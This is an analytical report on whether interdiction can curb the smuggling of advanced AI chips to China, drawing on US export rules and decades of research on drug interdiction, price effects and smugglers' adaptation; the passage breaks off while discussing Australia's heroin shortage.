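# Whether interdiction can keep pace with demand for smuggled AI chips

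## How interdiction is meant to stop AI chip smuggling

AI chip smuggling is the trade in advanced processors that US law forbids anyone to send to China without a licence. The US introduced the first of these export controls in October 2022 because the chips are used to train and run the most capable AI models. Many still reach China. Epoch AI, a research group, counts allegations covering chips with the combined computing power of almost 300,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025.

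Interdiction means stopping forbidden goods on their way to the buyer, by seizing them, arresting the carriers or halting the shipment. Governments have tried it against cocaine, missiles and Cold War computers. An effort they could sustain might end AI chip smuggling, or might only reduce it and make smuggled chips more expensive. The outcome depends a good deal on what the goods are like, who handles them and how much a lost shipment costs.

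### The goods

An AI accelerator is a processor that performs many multiplications at once, which make up most of the computation in training or running a neural network. Nvidia designs the accelerators that matter most in chip smuggling. Its H100 dates from 2022, the H200 has more and faster memory than the H100, and the B200 belongs to the next generation.

Buyers can get an AI chip as a single card that slots into an ordinary server. More often they buy a server with eight chips, joined by fast links so the chips can share one job. The newest chips also come as a complete rack, about the size of a large refrigerator, with 72 chips wired together.

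*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Washington think tank CNAS, cites a smuggled order worth $120 million for servers holding 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 a chip and $400,000 a server. By comparison, Caulkins and Reuter's *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (2010) puts a kilogram of cocaine at around $15,000 on arrival in Miami.

| Goods | Weight | Price | Value per kilogram |
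|---|---|---|---|
| H100 card | about 1.2 kg | $25,000–30,000 | $21,000–25,000 |
| Server with eight H100s | about 130 kg | $400,000 | about $3,000 |
| Rack with 72 newer chips | about 1,360 kg | about $3 million | about $2,200 |
| Cocaine, wholesale in Miami | 1 kg | $15,000 | $15,000 |

The weights and the prices of the card and the rack are approximate. The server price is for a smuggled server, and the cocaine price is from 2010.

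By weight, a loose card is worth more than cocaine, but a server is worth only about a fifth as much as cocaine. The 2,400-chip order would have weighed some 39 tonnes, against eight tonnes for cocaine of the same value. Servers are too bulky to hide under a car, but they are lawful to own and ship almost anywhere, and one crate of computer equipment looks much like another. Smugglers can therefore send them as ordinary freight and lie about the contents or destination. Chinese sellers told reporters that they relabel shipments as tea or toys, according to CNAS. Freight is also cheap relative to the goods. Caulkins and Reuter note that FedEx would carry a kilogram of legal goods from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50. At $50 a kilogram, shipping a server would cost $6,500, under 2 per cent of its price.

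### The rules since October 2022

The United States first restricted these chips on 7 October 2022, through a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. BIS added to the controls a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed a licence even for chips they install elsewhere, which BIS restated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, which the Trump administration declined to enforce. The new administration restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had tailored to the earlier limits, in April 2025 and relented that summer. It loosened the controls more substantially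 on 15 January 2026. Under the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS decides case by case whether to license exports of the H200 and similar chips to China, and it caps those shipments at half the number that go to customers in the United States. It still presumes that it will refuse licences for stronger chips such as the B200. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026 and then stopped shipping them without saying why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026); Beijing had itself restricted imports. The latest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with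 an exception for US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements. It also requires a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that supplies Chinese companies with computing power above a threshold. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), puts that threshold at 12 million units of BIS's performance measure, or roughly 760 H100s.

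### From the maker to the Chinese buyer

A smuggled chip changes hands several times between the factory and a Chinese data centre, and most of those sales look normal. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan for Nvidia, which supplies server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. These companies sell to large customers or to distributors, who may sell to smaller resellers. At some point in this chain, a front company places an order that hides the real buyer. It takes delivery in a country where it may lawfully own the chips, then sends them on to China. This last step, passing lawfully bought goods to a forbidden buyer, is called diversion.

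A source told The Economist, for *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*, that smuggled chips often pass through several jurisdictions and front companies on their way to China, with doctored export papers and false labels to get them past customs. Moving goods through a third country in this way is called transshipment. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Senator Tom Cotton (2025) called Malaysia a high-risk point for transshipment, but credited Malaysian officials with a crackdown of their own.

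CNAS built its estimate of the trade around two kinds of front company. Some are shells that buy fairly small lots from resellers in third countries. Others are real cloud-computing businesses that order large volumes directly from server builders or chip makers, keep part of the hardware and re-export the rest. The cloud businesses are much harder to spot, because a supplier who checks will find a real data centre with customers.

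At the far end of the chain, Chinese distributors sell to the firms that equip data centres. Some universities and research institutes likely also buy restricted Nvidia chips directly, according to C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that works from trade and corporate records.

*Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, a Financial Times analysis from July 2025, reported that receiving and selling the restricted chips is legal in China. Drug dealers face much more legal risk at home. Caulkins and Reuter attribute 24 per cent of the retail price of cocaine in 1990 to compensation for the risk of prison and another 33 per cent to compensation for the risk of violence, much of it among dealers inside the United States. A reseller in Shenzhen faces no comparable threat from the police. So nearly all the legal risk in the chip trade has to come from enforcement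 before the chips enter China, or against people and companies with something to lose abroad.

### Risks and prices

The standard account of how enforcement affects an illegal trade comes from research on drugs, and was set out in Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman's *Risks and Prices* (1986). Smugglers work for profit, so when enforcement raises their costs, they pass the increase on to buyers. Some of those costs are direct expenses, such as replacing a seized load. Another is the extra pay smugglers want for the chance of arrest or loss, which economists call risk compensation. Miners and deep-sea divers likewise earn more than people who do similar work in safety.

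Caulkins and Reuter compare drug enforcement to a tax. On this view, a seizure does not by itself cause a shortage, because suppliers ship extra to allow for it. If police seize one-third of all drugs every year, traffickers ship 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram customers use, and customers pay for the half-kilogram that was seized.

The same reasoning gives the lowest price at which smuggling pays:

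P = (c + h + r) / (1 − s)

Here P is the landed price, or the price of the goods inside the destination country. The purchase price is c, h is the handling cost (freight, false papers and the upkeep of a front company), r is compensation for risk, and s is the share of goods lost on the way. The smuggler spends c + h + r on every unit shipped but gets paid only for the fraction 1 − s that arrives, so the price of each delivered unit has to cover its own cost and a share of the losses. If s is one-third, each dollar of cost per unit adds $1.50 to the landed price, for the same reason that the traffickers had to ship an extra half-kilogram for each kilogram delivered.

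In a hypothetical example, a smuggler buys a consignment of chips for $100,000, spends $5,000 on handling and wants $15,000 for the risk. If one consignment in five never arrives, the delivered price must be at least $120,000 / 0.8, or $150,000. The premium over the lawful price elsewhere is then $50,000, of which $30,000 covers the lost consignments. If losses double to two in five, the price rises to $200,000. If losses stay at one in five but the smuggler wants twice as much for the risk, it rises to $168,750.

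The higher smugglers' losses already are, the more a further loss raises their break-even price. An increase in losses from zero to 10 per cent raises that price by 11 per cent, while an increase from 50 to 60 per cent raises it by 25 per cent. A customs service that finds very little could therefore double its seizures with little effect on the price.

The effect of a seizure also depends on what the smuggler paid for the goods. Caulkins and Reuter put cocaine's export price at less than $1,500 a kilogram, a tenth of its price in Miami, so a trafficker can replace a lost load cheaply. A chip smuggler has paid Nvidia's price, or a reseller's, before moving the goods, so a seizure costs far more relative to what the cargo would have sold for. This is a reason to expect interdiction to work better on chips than on drugs, provided the chips can be found.

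Drugs also pass through many more hands after import than chips do. Reuter and Kleiman expected pressure on importers to have only a modest effect on street prices, because importing and high-level dealing account for a modest share of those prices. Caulkins and Reuter give the example of heroin that costs $50,000 a kilogram at the border and $500,000 on the street. An extra $25,000 at the border from interdiction would raise the street price by about 5 per cent if dealers passed on only that sum, or by 50 per cent if their own costs grew in proportion to the drug's value. Researchers have not settled which is closer to the truth. The dispute hardly matters for chips, because the price of a chip once imported is already close to what the data centre pays.

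The formula gives a minimum price, and a smuggler with few competitors can charge more. It also treats s and r as separate, though they tend to move together because officers who seize a shipment may also arrest someone. Finally, it assumes a settled market, and a sudden shock can push prices well away from break-even for weeks or months, though Caulkins and Reuter find that drug markets usually drift back.

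In *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, Pollack and Reuter (2014) reviewed the studies and concluded that prohibition raises drug prices far above those of a legal market, but found little evidence that tougher enforcement raises them further. The studies were few and had substantial problems, so this is only weak evidence that tougher enforcement has no effect. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that each extra inspector would raise the price of smuggled chips.

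### Where enforcement can act

When customs officers hold a crate of smuggled chips at an airport, they raise s, the share of smuggled goods lost before delivery. This is interdiction in the strict sense, and it hurts smugglers because they have already paid for the goods. The interdiction rate is the share of smuggled goods stopped before delivery. It can be lower than s because s also includes goods that are stolen or damaged.

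Prosecutors mostly act after the chips have been delivered. Singapore, for example, arrested three people on suspicion of diverting servers worth $390 million, a case that CNAS cites alongside its estimates. Punishment at that stage doesn't recover the chips, but it works through r by leading other smugglers to demand more money or give up. It also raises the detection rate, which is the share of smuggled goods that authorities or journalists ever learn about. A government can have a fairly high detection rate and still stop almost no shipments.

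The sums at stake may help explain why deterrence has been weak. CNAS estimates that three reported smuggling cases likely made $140 million in profit, while the annual BIS enforcement budget is $55 million. It also estimates that several of the documented cases could each have brought penalties of more than $200 million under the law, but it is unclear whether smugglers expect to pay them.

A supplier can also refuse a suspect buyer before any chips move. One refusal may only waste some paperwork and force the smuggler to register a new company, so h rises slightly. If every supplier refused, there would be no purchase price and the formula would not apply. This is the only kind of enforcement that could in principle end the trade without first making it unprofitable. The November 2026 rule relies heavily on supplier refusal. BIS now requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters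 to investigate who owns and controls their customers, and the licence requirement for five countries lets officials review many orders before the goods leave. A smuggler is harder to detect when it is a cloud company with real customers, because part of its order is legitimate.

### How smugglers adjust

Research on illegal markets distinguishes two ways that smuggling adapts to enforcement. In displacement, smugglers switch to another route, method or country when police target one. In replacement, new smugglers take over the business of those who were caught.

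Displacement, the shift of smuggling to other routes, limits what enforcement in any one place can achieve. Suppose the invented consignment, which lands at $150,000, could take a second route with the same risks and losses but $10,000 more in handling. Its landed price on that route would be $162,500. Once policing pushes the price on the original route above that figure, smugglers switch to the second, and further policing of the first adds nothing. BIS plainly expects such shifts, since its new licence requirement covers five countries at once and the Commerce Secretary can add others. C4ADS describes China's ability to acquire restricted chips as "sustained and adaptive".

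Arrests do less to stop smuggling when other people can replace those arrested. Caulkins and Reuter remark that when governments suppress drug production in one country, there seem to be plenty of farmers and criminals elsewhere to replace the lost production. A chip smuggler needs credit, contacts among distributors and a company that suppliers find credible. Anyone can register a shell company in a few days, but a cloud business that can plausibly order thousands of accelerators takes longer to build. Removing one should therefore disrupt smuggling for longer, at least if nobody has a second one ready.

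### What enforcement is for

Governments can have quite different goals for interdiction. One is prevention, which means that the goods do not arrive, or that too few arrive to matter. If the goods are a nuclear weapon design, even one delivery may count as a failure. But a single smuggled server cannot train an AI model near the frontier, so a government might reasonably count it as prevention if no Chinese company could assemble a large cluster from smuggled hardware.

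A less ambitious goal is to reduce the number of chips that get through. Or a government may settle for making smuggled chips more expensive. These two effects often go together, but not always. A Chinese company with a fixed budget of $30 million could buy 300 of the invented consignments at the lawful price of $100,000 each but only 200 at $150,000, so the higher price cuts the computing power it can buy by a third. A company that must have all 300, and has the money, will spend $45 million. Volume then stays the same, and the smugglers take in more than they would have from the first company. Caulkins and Reuter similarly argue that tighter drug supply increases dealers' revenues when demand responds little to price.

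US documents show signs of all these aims. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which announced the November rule, BIS described an aim of prevention. It wanted to ensure that Chinese companies could not get around existing restrictions by renting chips abroad. The rule's summary gives the more modest aim of undermining their ability to train advanced models. The January rule on the H200 aimed to limit quantity. It capped shipments and stated the intention that China's computing capabilities should not exceed those of the United States. An interdiction rate of 20 per cent would clearly fail to achieve the aim in the November announcement, but it might be worthwhile if the aim is to impose costs, depending on how much the inspectors, prosecutors and licensing officers cost.

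## Cocaine: forty years of seizures and falling prices

Cocaine offers the longest record of a rich government trying to stop a smuggled product before it reaches the buyer. US civilian agencies raised their annual spending on drug interdiction from $263 million in 1981 to $605 million in 1986. Their cocaine seizures rose from less than 2 tonnes in 1981 to over 25 tonnes in 1985. Yet the import price fell sharply, and official estimates of the quantity imported rose by 150 per cent.

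Some in Congress were disappointed with these results and wanted the armed forces to do more. The House of Representatives passed a bill that would have given the military the main responsibility for sealing the borders, but it never became law. The Pentagon asked RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, what a larger military role could achieve. In *Sealing the Borders*, Reuter, Crawford and Cave (1988) concluded that a larger role would probably do little to reduce cocaine use.

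### A simulation of smugglers who learn

The RAND researchers built a simulation called SOAR (Simulation of Adaptive Response), in which smugglers notice where loads are being lost and go elsewhere. Earlier studies had assumed that smugglers would keep using the same routes, equipment and load sizes however hard the police pressed them.

The cocaine version has eleven routes: five by air, five by sea and one by land from Mexico. At the start, a shipment has a 20 per cent chance of interception by air, 23 per cent by sea and 10 per cent by land. The land route is the safest but the most expensive. Moving a load costs $120,000 by land, compared with $20,000 by air and $16,000 by sea, and land couriers carry only 50 kilograms at a time. A standard consignment weighs 250 kilograms, and one leaves about every 17 hours. Over a year the smugglers have to deliver 127.75 tonnes, regardless of how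 much the police seize.

Before each shipment, the smugglers estimate the risk on every route from what happened to earlier loads, giving more weight to recent losses. They then pick a route at random, with higher odds for those that look cheapest once risk is included. The researchers compare this to a gambler with two slot machines who mostly plays the one that has paid better, but sometimes tries the other in case early luck was misleading. Crawford and Reuter (1988), in *Simulation of Adaptive Response*, tested other rules. When smugglers always took the route that looked cheapest, the police could predict the timing of their moves and exploit it. When costs hardly affected the choice, smugglers kept sending loads down routes where they were bound to lose them.

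A seizure costs the smugglers the drugs, at $7,500 a kilogram, along with legal fees and often a plane or boat. They also have to pay crews for the risk of prison. In SOAR, that pay rises with the square of the perceived chance of interception, so an air crew wants $192,000 when the chance is 20 per cent and $1.2 million when it is 50 per cent.

The researchers raised the chance of interception to 50 per cent on some routes, a level they thought the agencies were unlikely to exceed. The heavily policed routes stayed the same all year in some runs and changed without warning in others.

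| Routes raised to 50% | Cocaine seized | Cocaine smuggling costs | Cocaine consumption | Marijuana smuggling costs | Marijuana imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, fixed | +7% | +2% | −1% | +4% | −1% |
| Two, changing | +28% | +12% | −5% | +24% | −9% |
| Three, changing | +47% | +20% | −8% | +44% | −16% |
| Five, changing | +79% | +38% | −15% | +83% | −31% |
| Ten | +141% | +70% | −25% | +166% | −60% |

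The seizure and cost figures come from runs in which smugglers deliver a fixed amount, while the consumption and import figures come from runs in which users buy less as the price rises. Two of the figures are wrong in the summary of *Sealing the Borders*, which puts the rise in cocaine seizures on five routes at 58 per cent and the rise in marijuana costs on ten routes at 66 per cent. The tonnages in the body of the study give 79 per cent for the cocaine seizures, and the dollar totals give 166 per cent for the marijuana costs.

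With five routes under pressure, the agencies seize 58.3 tonnes of cocaine instead of 32.5, and smuggling costs rise by 38 per cent. But the cost of getting cocaine to the final user rises by only about 4 per cent, because smuggling accounts for about a tenth of the retail price and dealers inside the United States account for most of the rest. Even with ten routes under pressure, the user's cost rises by less than 10 per cent. Smugglers then spend about $8,000 more per kilogram, compared with a street price of $250,000 at the time.

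The smugglers also shift to the land route, whose share of delivered cocaine rises from 8 to 28 per cent when the other ten routes are dangerous. So although the chance of interception more than doubles on almost every route, the share of all cocaine seized, by weight, rises only from 20 to 38 per cent.

A 25 per cent fall in consumption would still be a considerable success, but the estimate depends on assumptions that the researchers chose to favour interdiction. They assumed users would cut consumption by 2 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in price, which they thought too high for a market with so many addicts, at least in the short run. If users cut back by only half a per cent for each 1 per cent rise, consumption would fall by roughly 7 per cent. On the other hand, smugglers in SOAR may adapt too quickly, since they all share the same information and act on it fairly fast.

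The estimate of a small effect on users also assumes that dealers raise retail prices by little more than the extra dollars they pay. Caulkins and Reuter point out that in the 1980s and early 1990s retail cocaine prices moved almost in proportion to wholesale prices. If changes in wholesale prices caused the changes in retail prices, interdiction would be far more powerful than SOAR implies. But both prices were falling for most of that period, and something else may have been lowering both.

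AI chips have no comparable markup after import, so data centres would bear almost all of a 38 per cent rise in smugglers' costs. But chip smugglers could make a similar retreat to the one traffickers made to the land route, because this takes only one passage that the authorities cannot police well, and chip smugglers may have several.

### Why marijuana smugglers suffered more

Marijuana cost $10 a kilogram at export and cocaine cost $7,500, so buying the drug made up only 35 per cent of marijuana smugglers' costs at the start of the simulation, compared with 85 per cent for cocaine smugglers. Much of the rest went to crews, whose pay rises steeply with risk. Marijuana was also much bulkier. Reuter and colleagues estimated that marijuana imports weighed about fifty times as much as cocaine imports, and a boat carrying several tonnes is hard to hide.

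SOAR left out the possibility of growing marijuana in the United States instead of importing it. Greater pressure on ships from Colombia had already encouraged American growers, and smugglers had turned back to Mexico, whose share of imports rose from 3 per cent in 1978 to 22 per cent in the mid-1980s by official estimates. The researchers said the government had in effect given domestic growers tariff protection. The 60 per cent fall in imports is therefore a poor guide to how much less marijuana Americans would have smoked. Higher prices for smuggled chips could help Chinese chip makers in the same way, to the extent that their chips can do the same work.

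Smuggled chips are closer to cocaine in their cost structure. The purchase price makes up most of the cost, so paying couriers and front-company directors more for their risk adds relatively little.

### Patrols that smugglers cannot predict

In the cocaine runs, heavy policing of two fixed routes raises smugglers' costs by 2 per cent. When the two policed routes keep changing, costs rise by 12 per cent. Smugglers can avoid a dangerous route only if they can use past losses to predict where the danger will be. If the patrols have moved by the time smugglers react to a seizure, switching routes may lead to another one.

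Moving patrols unpredictably also has drawbacks. Officers who stay in one place learn the terrain and its usual traffic, and every move uses up time and equipment. The agencies must also keep the moves secret, which is difficult when smugglers can bribe junior officials for information. Reuter and colleagues therefore stopped short of recommending that patrols shift constantly.

Export controls tend to resemble the fixed patrols, because governments publish the rules. A smuggler can see from the November 2026 rule that chips bound for Malaysia need a licence. Unannounced inspections of data centres or warehouses would be more like random patrols, because a front company could not tell from one delivery whether the next would be safe.

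More patrols and radar planes would not have helped much, because officers could not reliably tell smugglers from everyone else. The Coast Guard found drugs on only 4 per cent of the vessels it boarded, and on about 12 per cent of those it boarded on a tip. An intensive effort could also fail because smugglers waited for it to end. In two Hat Trick operations, the Navy helped to blockade Colombia's coast just after the autumn marijuana harvest. Marijuana and cocaine both keep for six months with moderate loss of quality. During the second operation, smugglers appear to have held stocks back in Colombia, and retail prices in the United States did not rise.

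Reuter and colleagues did expect interdiction to work against bulky goods from far away, which travel in conspicuous vessels, stay in view for a long time and can be unloaded in few places. Their example was Japanese cars, which they thought the United States could keep out with little effort. AI servers are heavy enough to fit this description, and most come from a handful of manufacturers, but they are much harder than cars to distinguish from lawful freight.

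### More prisoners and cheaper cocaine

SOAR predicted that tougher enforcement would raise the price of cocaine a little, but the price kept falling as enforcement became much harsher. Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that a cocaine seller's risk of prison was more than five times as high in 2005 as in 1985. Yet the price in 2005, adjusted for purity, was a quarter of what it had been. Most of the decline came in the 1980s, but the price fell by about another 25 per cent between 2000 and 2007. By then US prisons and jails held about half a million drug offenders.

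Interdiction sometimes coincided with a shortage. In 1989 and 1990, US efforts and the Colombian government's fight against the Medellín traffickers pushed cocaine prices up by 50 to 100 per cent at the peak. The disruption lasted about 18 months. The annual average price rose less, from $190 to $235 per pure gram, and then resumed its long decline.

Weaker demand probably explains part of the fall in prices. The estimated number of chronic cocaine users in the United States dropped by a third between 1988 and 2000. Dealers may also have needed less compensation for the risk of violence, the largest component of the 1990 retail price, as users and sellers aged and the streets became safer. Caulkins and Reuter have little direct evidence for this, and they doubt that changes in demand fully explain the falling prices.

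Another explanation, from RAND's *Sealing the Borders*, is that smugglers improve with practice. Someone who has delivered several loads knows which pilots are reliable, which buyers pay and which officials take bribes, so each later load is cheaper and safer to deliver. As experience builds up across the trade, smugglers can supply more at a lower price even if the police make more seizures. Arrests may not reverse this, because the police are more likely to catch beginners than the experienced smugglers who keep prices down. RAND presented the idea as an illustration because it could not test the main assumptions. The idea would apply to chips too, since people who have smuggled Nvidia servers since 2022 have had four years to learn which distributors question their buyers.

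Cocaine might have become even cheaper without enforcement, so the price record doesn't prove that enforcement achieved nothing. Caulkins and Reuter, and later Pollack and Reuter, attribute cocaine's high price mainly to prohibition itself and very little to the later increase in enforcement. Their figures mostly reflect the imprisonment of dealers inside the United States. Chip resellers inside China face no such threat, so the figures are only indirect evidence of what harsher penalties for front companies outside China might do.

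### Stopping a trade before it grows

Caulkins and Reuter think enforcement is better at preventing a mass drug market than at shrinking one. In a small market, buyers and sellers struggle to find each other, and police can make selling risky for every dealer. Once the market is large, there are too many dealers for the same police force to do this. If sales grow tenfold while enforcement grows fivefold, the risk per kilogram falls by half.

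Large markets also recover from arrests more easily. Buyers know several sellers, and a dealer can ask a supplier for more when a competitor goes to prison. In an emerging market, the number of capable smugglers may limit the size of the trade, so removing one leaves customers unserved. New high-level dealers usually learn the business from existing ones, so arresting the first few is especially valuable.

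In most models of this process, the tipping point between a small market and a large one comes early, at perhaps a tenth or a fifth of the market's eventual size. The market might pass it before the government realises there is a problem. Shrinking a large market back to a small one is much harder. Caulkins and Reuter say communist China's suppression of opium in the 1950s was perhaps the last time a whole country did this, and they know of no democracy that has done it to a mass market.

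There is little evidence that enforcement has prevented drug markets from forming, because a market that never formed is hard to study. One possible case is methamphetamine in Missouri, where the drug was still uncommon in the mid-1990s although it was already popular on the West Coast. Enforcement may have delayed its spread by a decade or more, but nobody can show that it did.

Part of this argument depends on drug users introducing their friends to the drug, which has no close equivalent in data centres. But a fixed number of officers is spread thinner as a trade grows, whatever the smuggled product. Chip smuggling still involves fewer people than the cocaine trade, in which roughly a million Americans sell at retail each year. Chip enforcers therefore have an opportunity that drug police lost long ago, although a trade of hundreds of thousands of chips is no longer small.

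### How the routes multiplied

SOAR's routes were abstract. *Modeling cocaine traffickers and counterdrug interdiction forces as a complex adaptive system* (Magliocca, McSweeney and colleagues, 2019) simulates displacement across real geography. Its model, NarcoLogic, tracks cocaine through Central America month by month from 2001 to 2014.

Two trafficking organisations decide which local transport groups to use. Each group buys cocaine from a supplier and sends it on to one or more groups further along. A single interdiction agency sends its limited patrols wherever it expects the most success. If a load crosses a patrolled stretch, the agency seizes all of it, and the sending and receiving groups raise their estimates of the danger. The organisations then either spread their shipments over more places or concentrate on fewer. Long journeys with few middlemen bring the highest profits but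 leave the cocaine exposed for longer.

In the NarcoLogic simulation, traffickers begin with direct trips to the northern countries, such as Guatemala and Honduras. As they lose loads, they switch to shorter and less profitable hops, and the traffic moves south. The actual trade also moved south. In the model, traffickers entering a new area first send large loads through one or two places. When seizures begin there, they split the loads among many locations, and the total passing through stays level or increases. Researchers call the move to new areas the balloon effect, because squeezing one part of a balloon makes another swell, and they call the scattering the cockroach effect.

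Magliocca and colleagues compared the simulation with a US government database of known cocaine shipments. It matched the timing or volume of the traffic reasonably well in most of the eight districts they examined. A version without the two central organisations, in which each transport group responded only to its own neighbours, did much worse. This suggests that the trade adapts so well partly because someone can see losses across the whole network and redirect shipments. A broker who works with front companies in several countries could play the same role in chip smuggling.

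The researchers conclude that interdiction is why cocaine trafficking is so widespread. They cite official figures showing that the area in which traffickers operate between South America and the United States grew from 2 million to 7 million square miles between 1996 and 2017. A patrol force that stayed the same size would have ended that period with less than a third of its initial strength per square mile.

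NarcoLogic is good evidence that seizures move the trade around, but it can't show whether they shrink it. The researchers took the total amount of cocaine entering Central America from the government database, so in the simulation that total rises over time whatever the patrols do. Without interdiction, it might have grown even faster. The database also probably misses traffic in places where nobody was looking.

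### Record seizures and record production

At the launch of the 2026 World Drug Report, Chloé Carpentier of the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) said that cocaine manufacture had grown nearly fivefold in ten years to its highest level yet (CND Blog, *CND Chair’s Special Event to commemorate the International Day against Drug Abuse*, 2026). UNODC figures published on ReliefWeb put production in 2023 at 3,708 tonnes, a third more than in 2022. Authorities around the world seized 2,275 tonnes in 2023, 68 per cent more than in 2019. The number of users had grown from 17 million to 25 million in a decade.

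Dividing seizures by production gives 61 per cent, but this is not a reliable interdiction rate. UNODC estimates production as pure cocaine, while police forces generally report the weight of what they seize, including anything mixed into it. If seized cocaine were 70 per cent pure on average, the figure would fall to 43 per cent. Some of the cocaine seized in 2023 was also made earlier, when output was lower. If all of it dated from 2022, the original 61 per cent would rise to 82 per cent. Two agencies may also count the same joint seizure, and the total includes cocaine taken from dealers long after it crossed a border.

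The production figure is an estimate based on the area planted with coca and the estimated cocaine yield per hectare. NDTV reported that the surge in 2023 came partly from updated yield data and partly from more coca fields in Colombia. Revising the yield estimate changes the apparent interdiction rate even if actual production and seizures stay the same.

Even a perfectly measured seizure rate would be hard to interpret. Reuter and colleagues note that when a drug is cheap to replace, smugglers may spend less on avoiding detection and accept more losses. When enforcement is effective enough, they may abandon a route, and seizures there will fall. Between 1981 and 1985, US marijuana seizures halved while cocaine seizures soared, yet Reuter and colleagues believed interdiction was doing more to restrict marijuana than cocaine.

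If authorities do stop about 40 per cent of the world's cocaine, the market's growth shows how much loss smugglers can absorb when the product is cheap at the source. At Caulkins and Reuter's export price of $1,500 per kilogram, losing 40 per cent of a consignment adds $1,000 to the purchase cost of each kilogram that arrives. The same loss rate would add almost $17,000 to the purchase cost of each $25,000 card that arrives.

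Europe provides a recent case of displacement. UNRIC's *Europe, the world's second-largest market for cocaine* (2026) reports that seizures in Western and Central Europe increased sevenfold between 2014 and 2023. In 2024 traffickers moved away from the large shipments they had often hidden among fruit. Carpentier described a shift from the big North Sea ports to smaller ones, where there may be less interdiction, and to countries further south. Marijuana smugglers also cut the size of their loads when the US Coast Guard increased patrols in the late 1970s. With smaller loads, traffickers lose less in each seizure and the authorities have more shipments to find.

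### Strikes on suspected drug boats

Since September 2025 the US military has been destroying boats it suspects of carrying drugs, first in the Caribbean and then also in the eastern Pacific. The strikes had killed more than 100 people by the end of that year. President Trump has defended them by saying that each boat destroyed saves 25,000 American lives. At that rate, destroying seven boats would save 175,000 lives. Carpentier put overdose deaths worldwide at 172,000 in 2023, most of them from opioids.

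Deterrence is a better argument for the strikes. A crew that risks death instead of prison will want much more money, and some sailors will refuse to go at all. But the extra pay is small relative to the retail price of cocaine. Suppose four crew members each demand an extra $250,000 to carry one tonne, which adds $1,000 to the cost of a kilogram. If the military also destroys one boat in three, the smuggler spends $3,750 on cocaine and extra pay for every kilogram delivered, compared with $1,500 without strikes or losses. The difference, excluding the cost of the boats, is about 2 per cent of a retail price of $100 a gram.

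The strikes could have a larger effect if smugglers ran out of willing crews. Smugglers would then have good reason to put more cocaine into containers on commercial ships. The military can hardly sink those ships on suspicion, so officers would have to search them.

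## Three drug shortages: methamphetamine, heroin and fentanyl

The cocaine shortage of 1989 and 1990 at most doubled the price and passed in about 18 months. Other drug shortages have been more severe. Methamphetamine became scarce in the United States in 1995 and heroin in Australia at the start of 2001, in both cases after the authorities acted against a few large suppliers. Fentanyl may have become scarce in North America in 2023. These episodes are the best evidence that governments can cut the supply of a smuggled product, at least for a while.

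### Methamphetamine in 1995

Illegal laboratories made methamphetamine from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, two chemicals used in cold medicines, and depended on the legal chemical industry for both. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) at first struggled to keep up with the laboratories. The DEA's *Methamphetamine Situation in the United States* recounts that a 1988 law made companies keep records of bulk sales but exempted tablets, because the firms that sold them had lobbied hard. Within a month, investigators found ephedrine tablets at an illegal laboratory for the first time. In April 1994 the DEA extended the record-keeping to ephedrine tablets. The DEA's public notice *Combination Ephedrine And Pseudoephedrine Drug Products Are Being Seized* reports that laboratories soon switched to other medicines.

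The DEA did better when it went after the suppliers. Between May and December 1995 it seized over 25 tonnes of the two chemicals from three companies that were selling to traffickers. Records from one such manufacturer showed that it had bought about 191 tonnes in 17 months, or 25 tonnes roughly every ten weeks. The traffickers could have replaced the lost stock fairly quickly if their suppliers had stayed in business.

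Foreign governments helped too. In 1994, US and Dutch customs officers stopped 12 tonnes of ephedrine on its way to Mexico, some of it addressed to firms that did not exist. Investigators traced part of it to a Czech producer that had sold through three Swiss brokers. India and the Czech Republic then tightened their export controls.

*The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) compared the methamphetamine market before and after the crackdown, using drug prices, hospital records and arrests. The timing supports the view that the crackdown reduced methamphetamine use, because use had been rising and a gradual change in habits would not have reversed it so abruptly in mid-1995.

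| Measure | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Nearly complete within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | −50% | Nearly complete within 18 months |
| Treatment admissions | −35% | Nearly complete within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | −50% | Nearly complete within 18 months |

The share of arrestees who had used methamphetamine also fell by 55 per cent, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no sign of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. They thought this was quite possibly the DEA's greatest success against the supply of a major drug. They attributed it to the small number of companies supplying the ingredients and doubted that the agency could repeat it with cocaine or heroin.

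The laboratories probably recovered by finding other sources. Pseudoephedrine tablets were still unregulated at the end of 1995, and the DEA had only proposed a rule covering some of them. Smugglers later brought in pseudoephedrine from Canada by the tonne, and the DEA obtained arrest warrants for 89 alleged traffickers in a single operation. The authorities interrupted the supply a second time in 1998 and 1999, according to an investigation by The Oregonian described in Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*.

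### Heroin in Australia

In mid-2000, 99 per cent of the injecting drug users in an Australian survey said heroin was easy or very easy to get. A year later, 88 per cent said it was difficult. The change came within weeks and affected the whole country. Moore and Schnepel (2021), in *Opioid Use, Health and Crime*, calculate that the price of heroin, adjusted for purity, rose by 400 per cent in less than a year.

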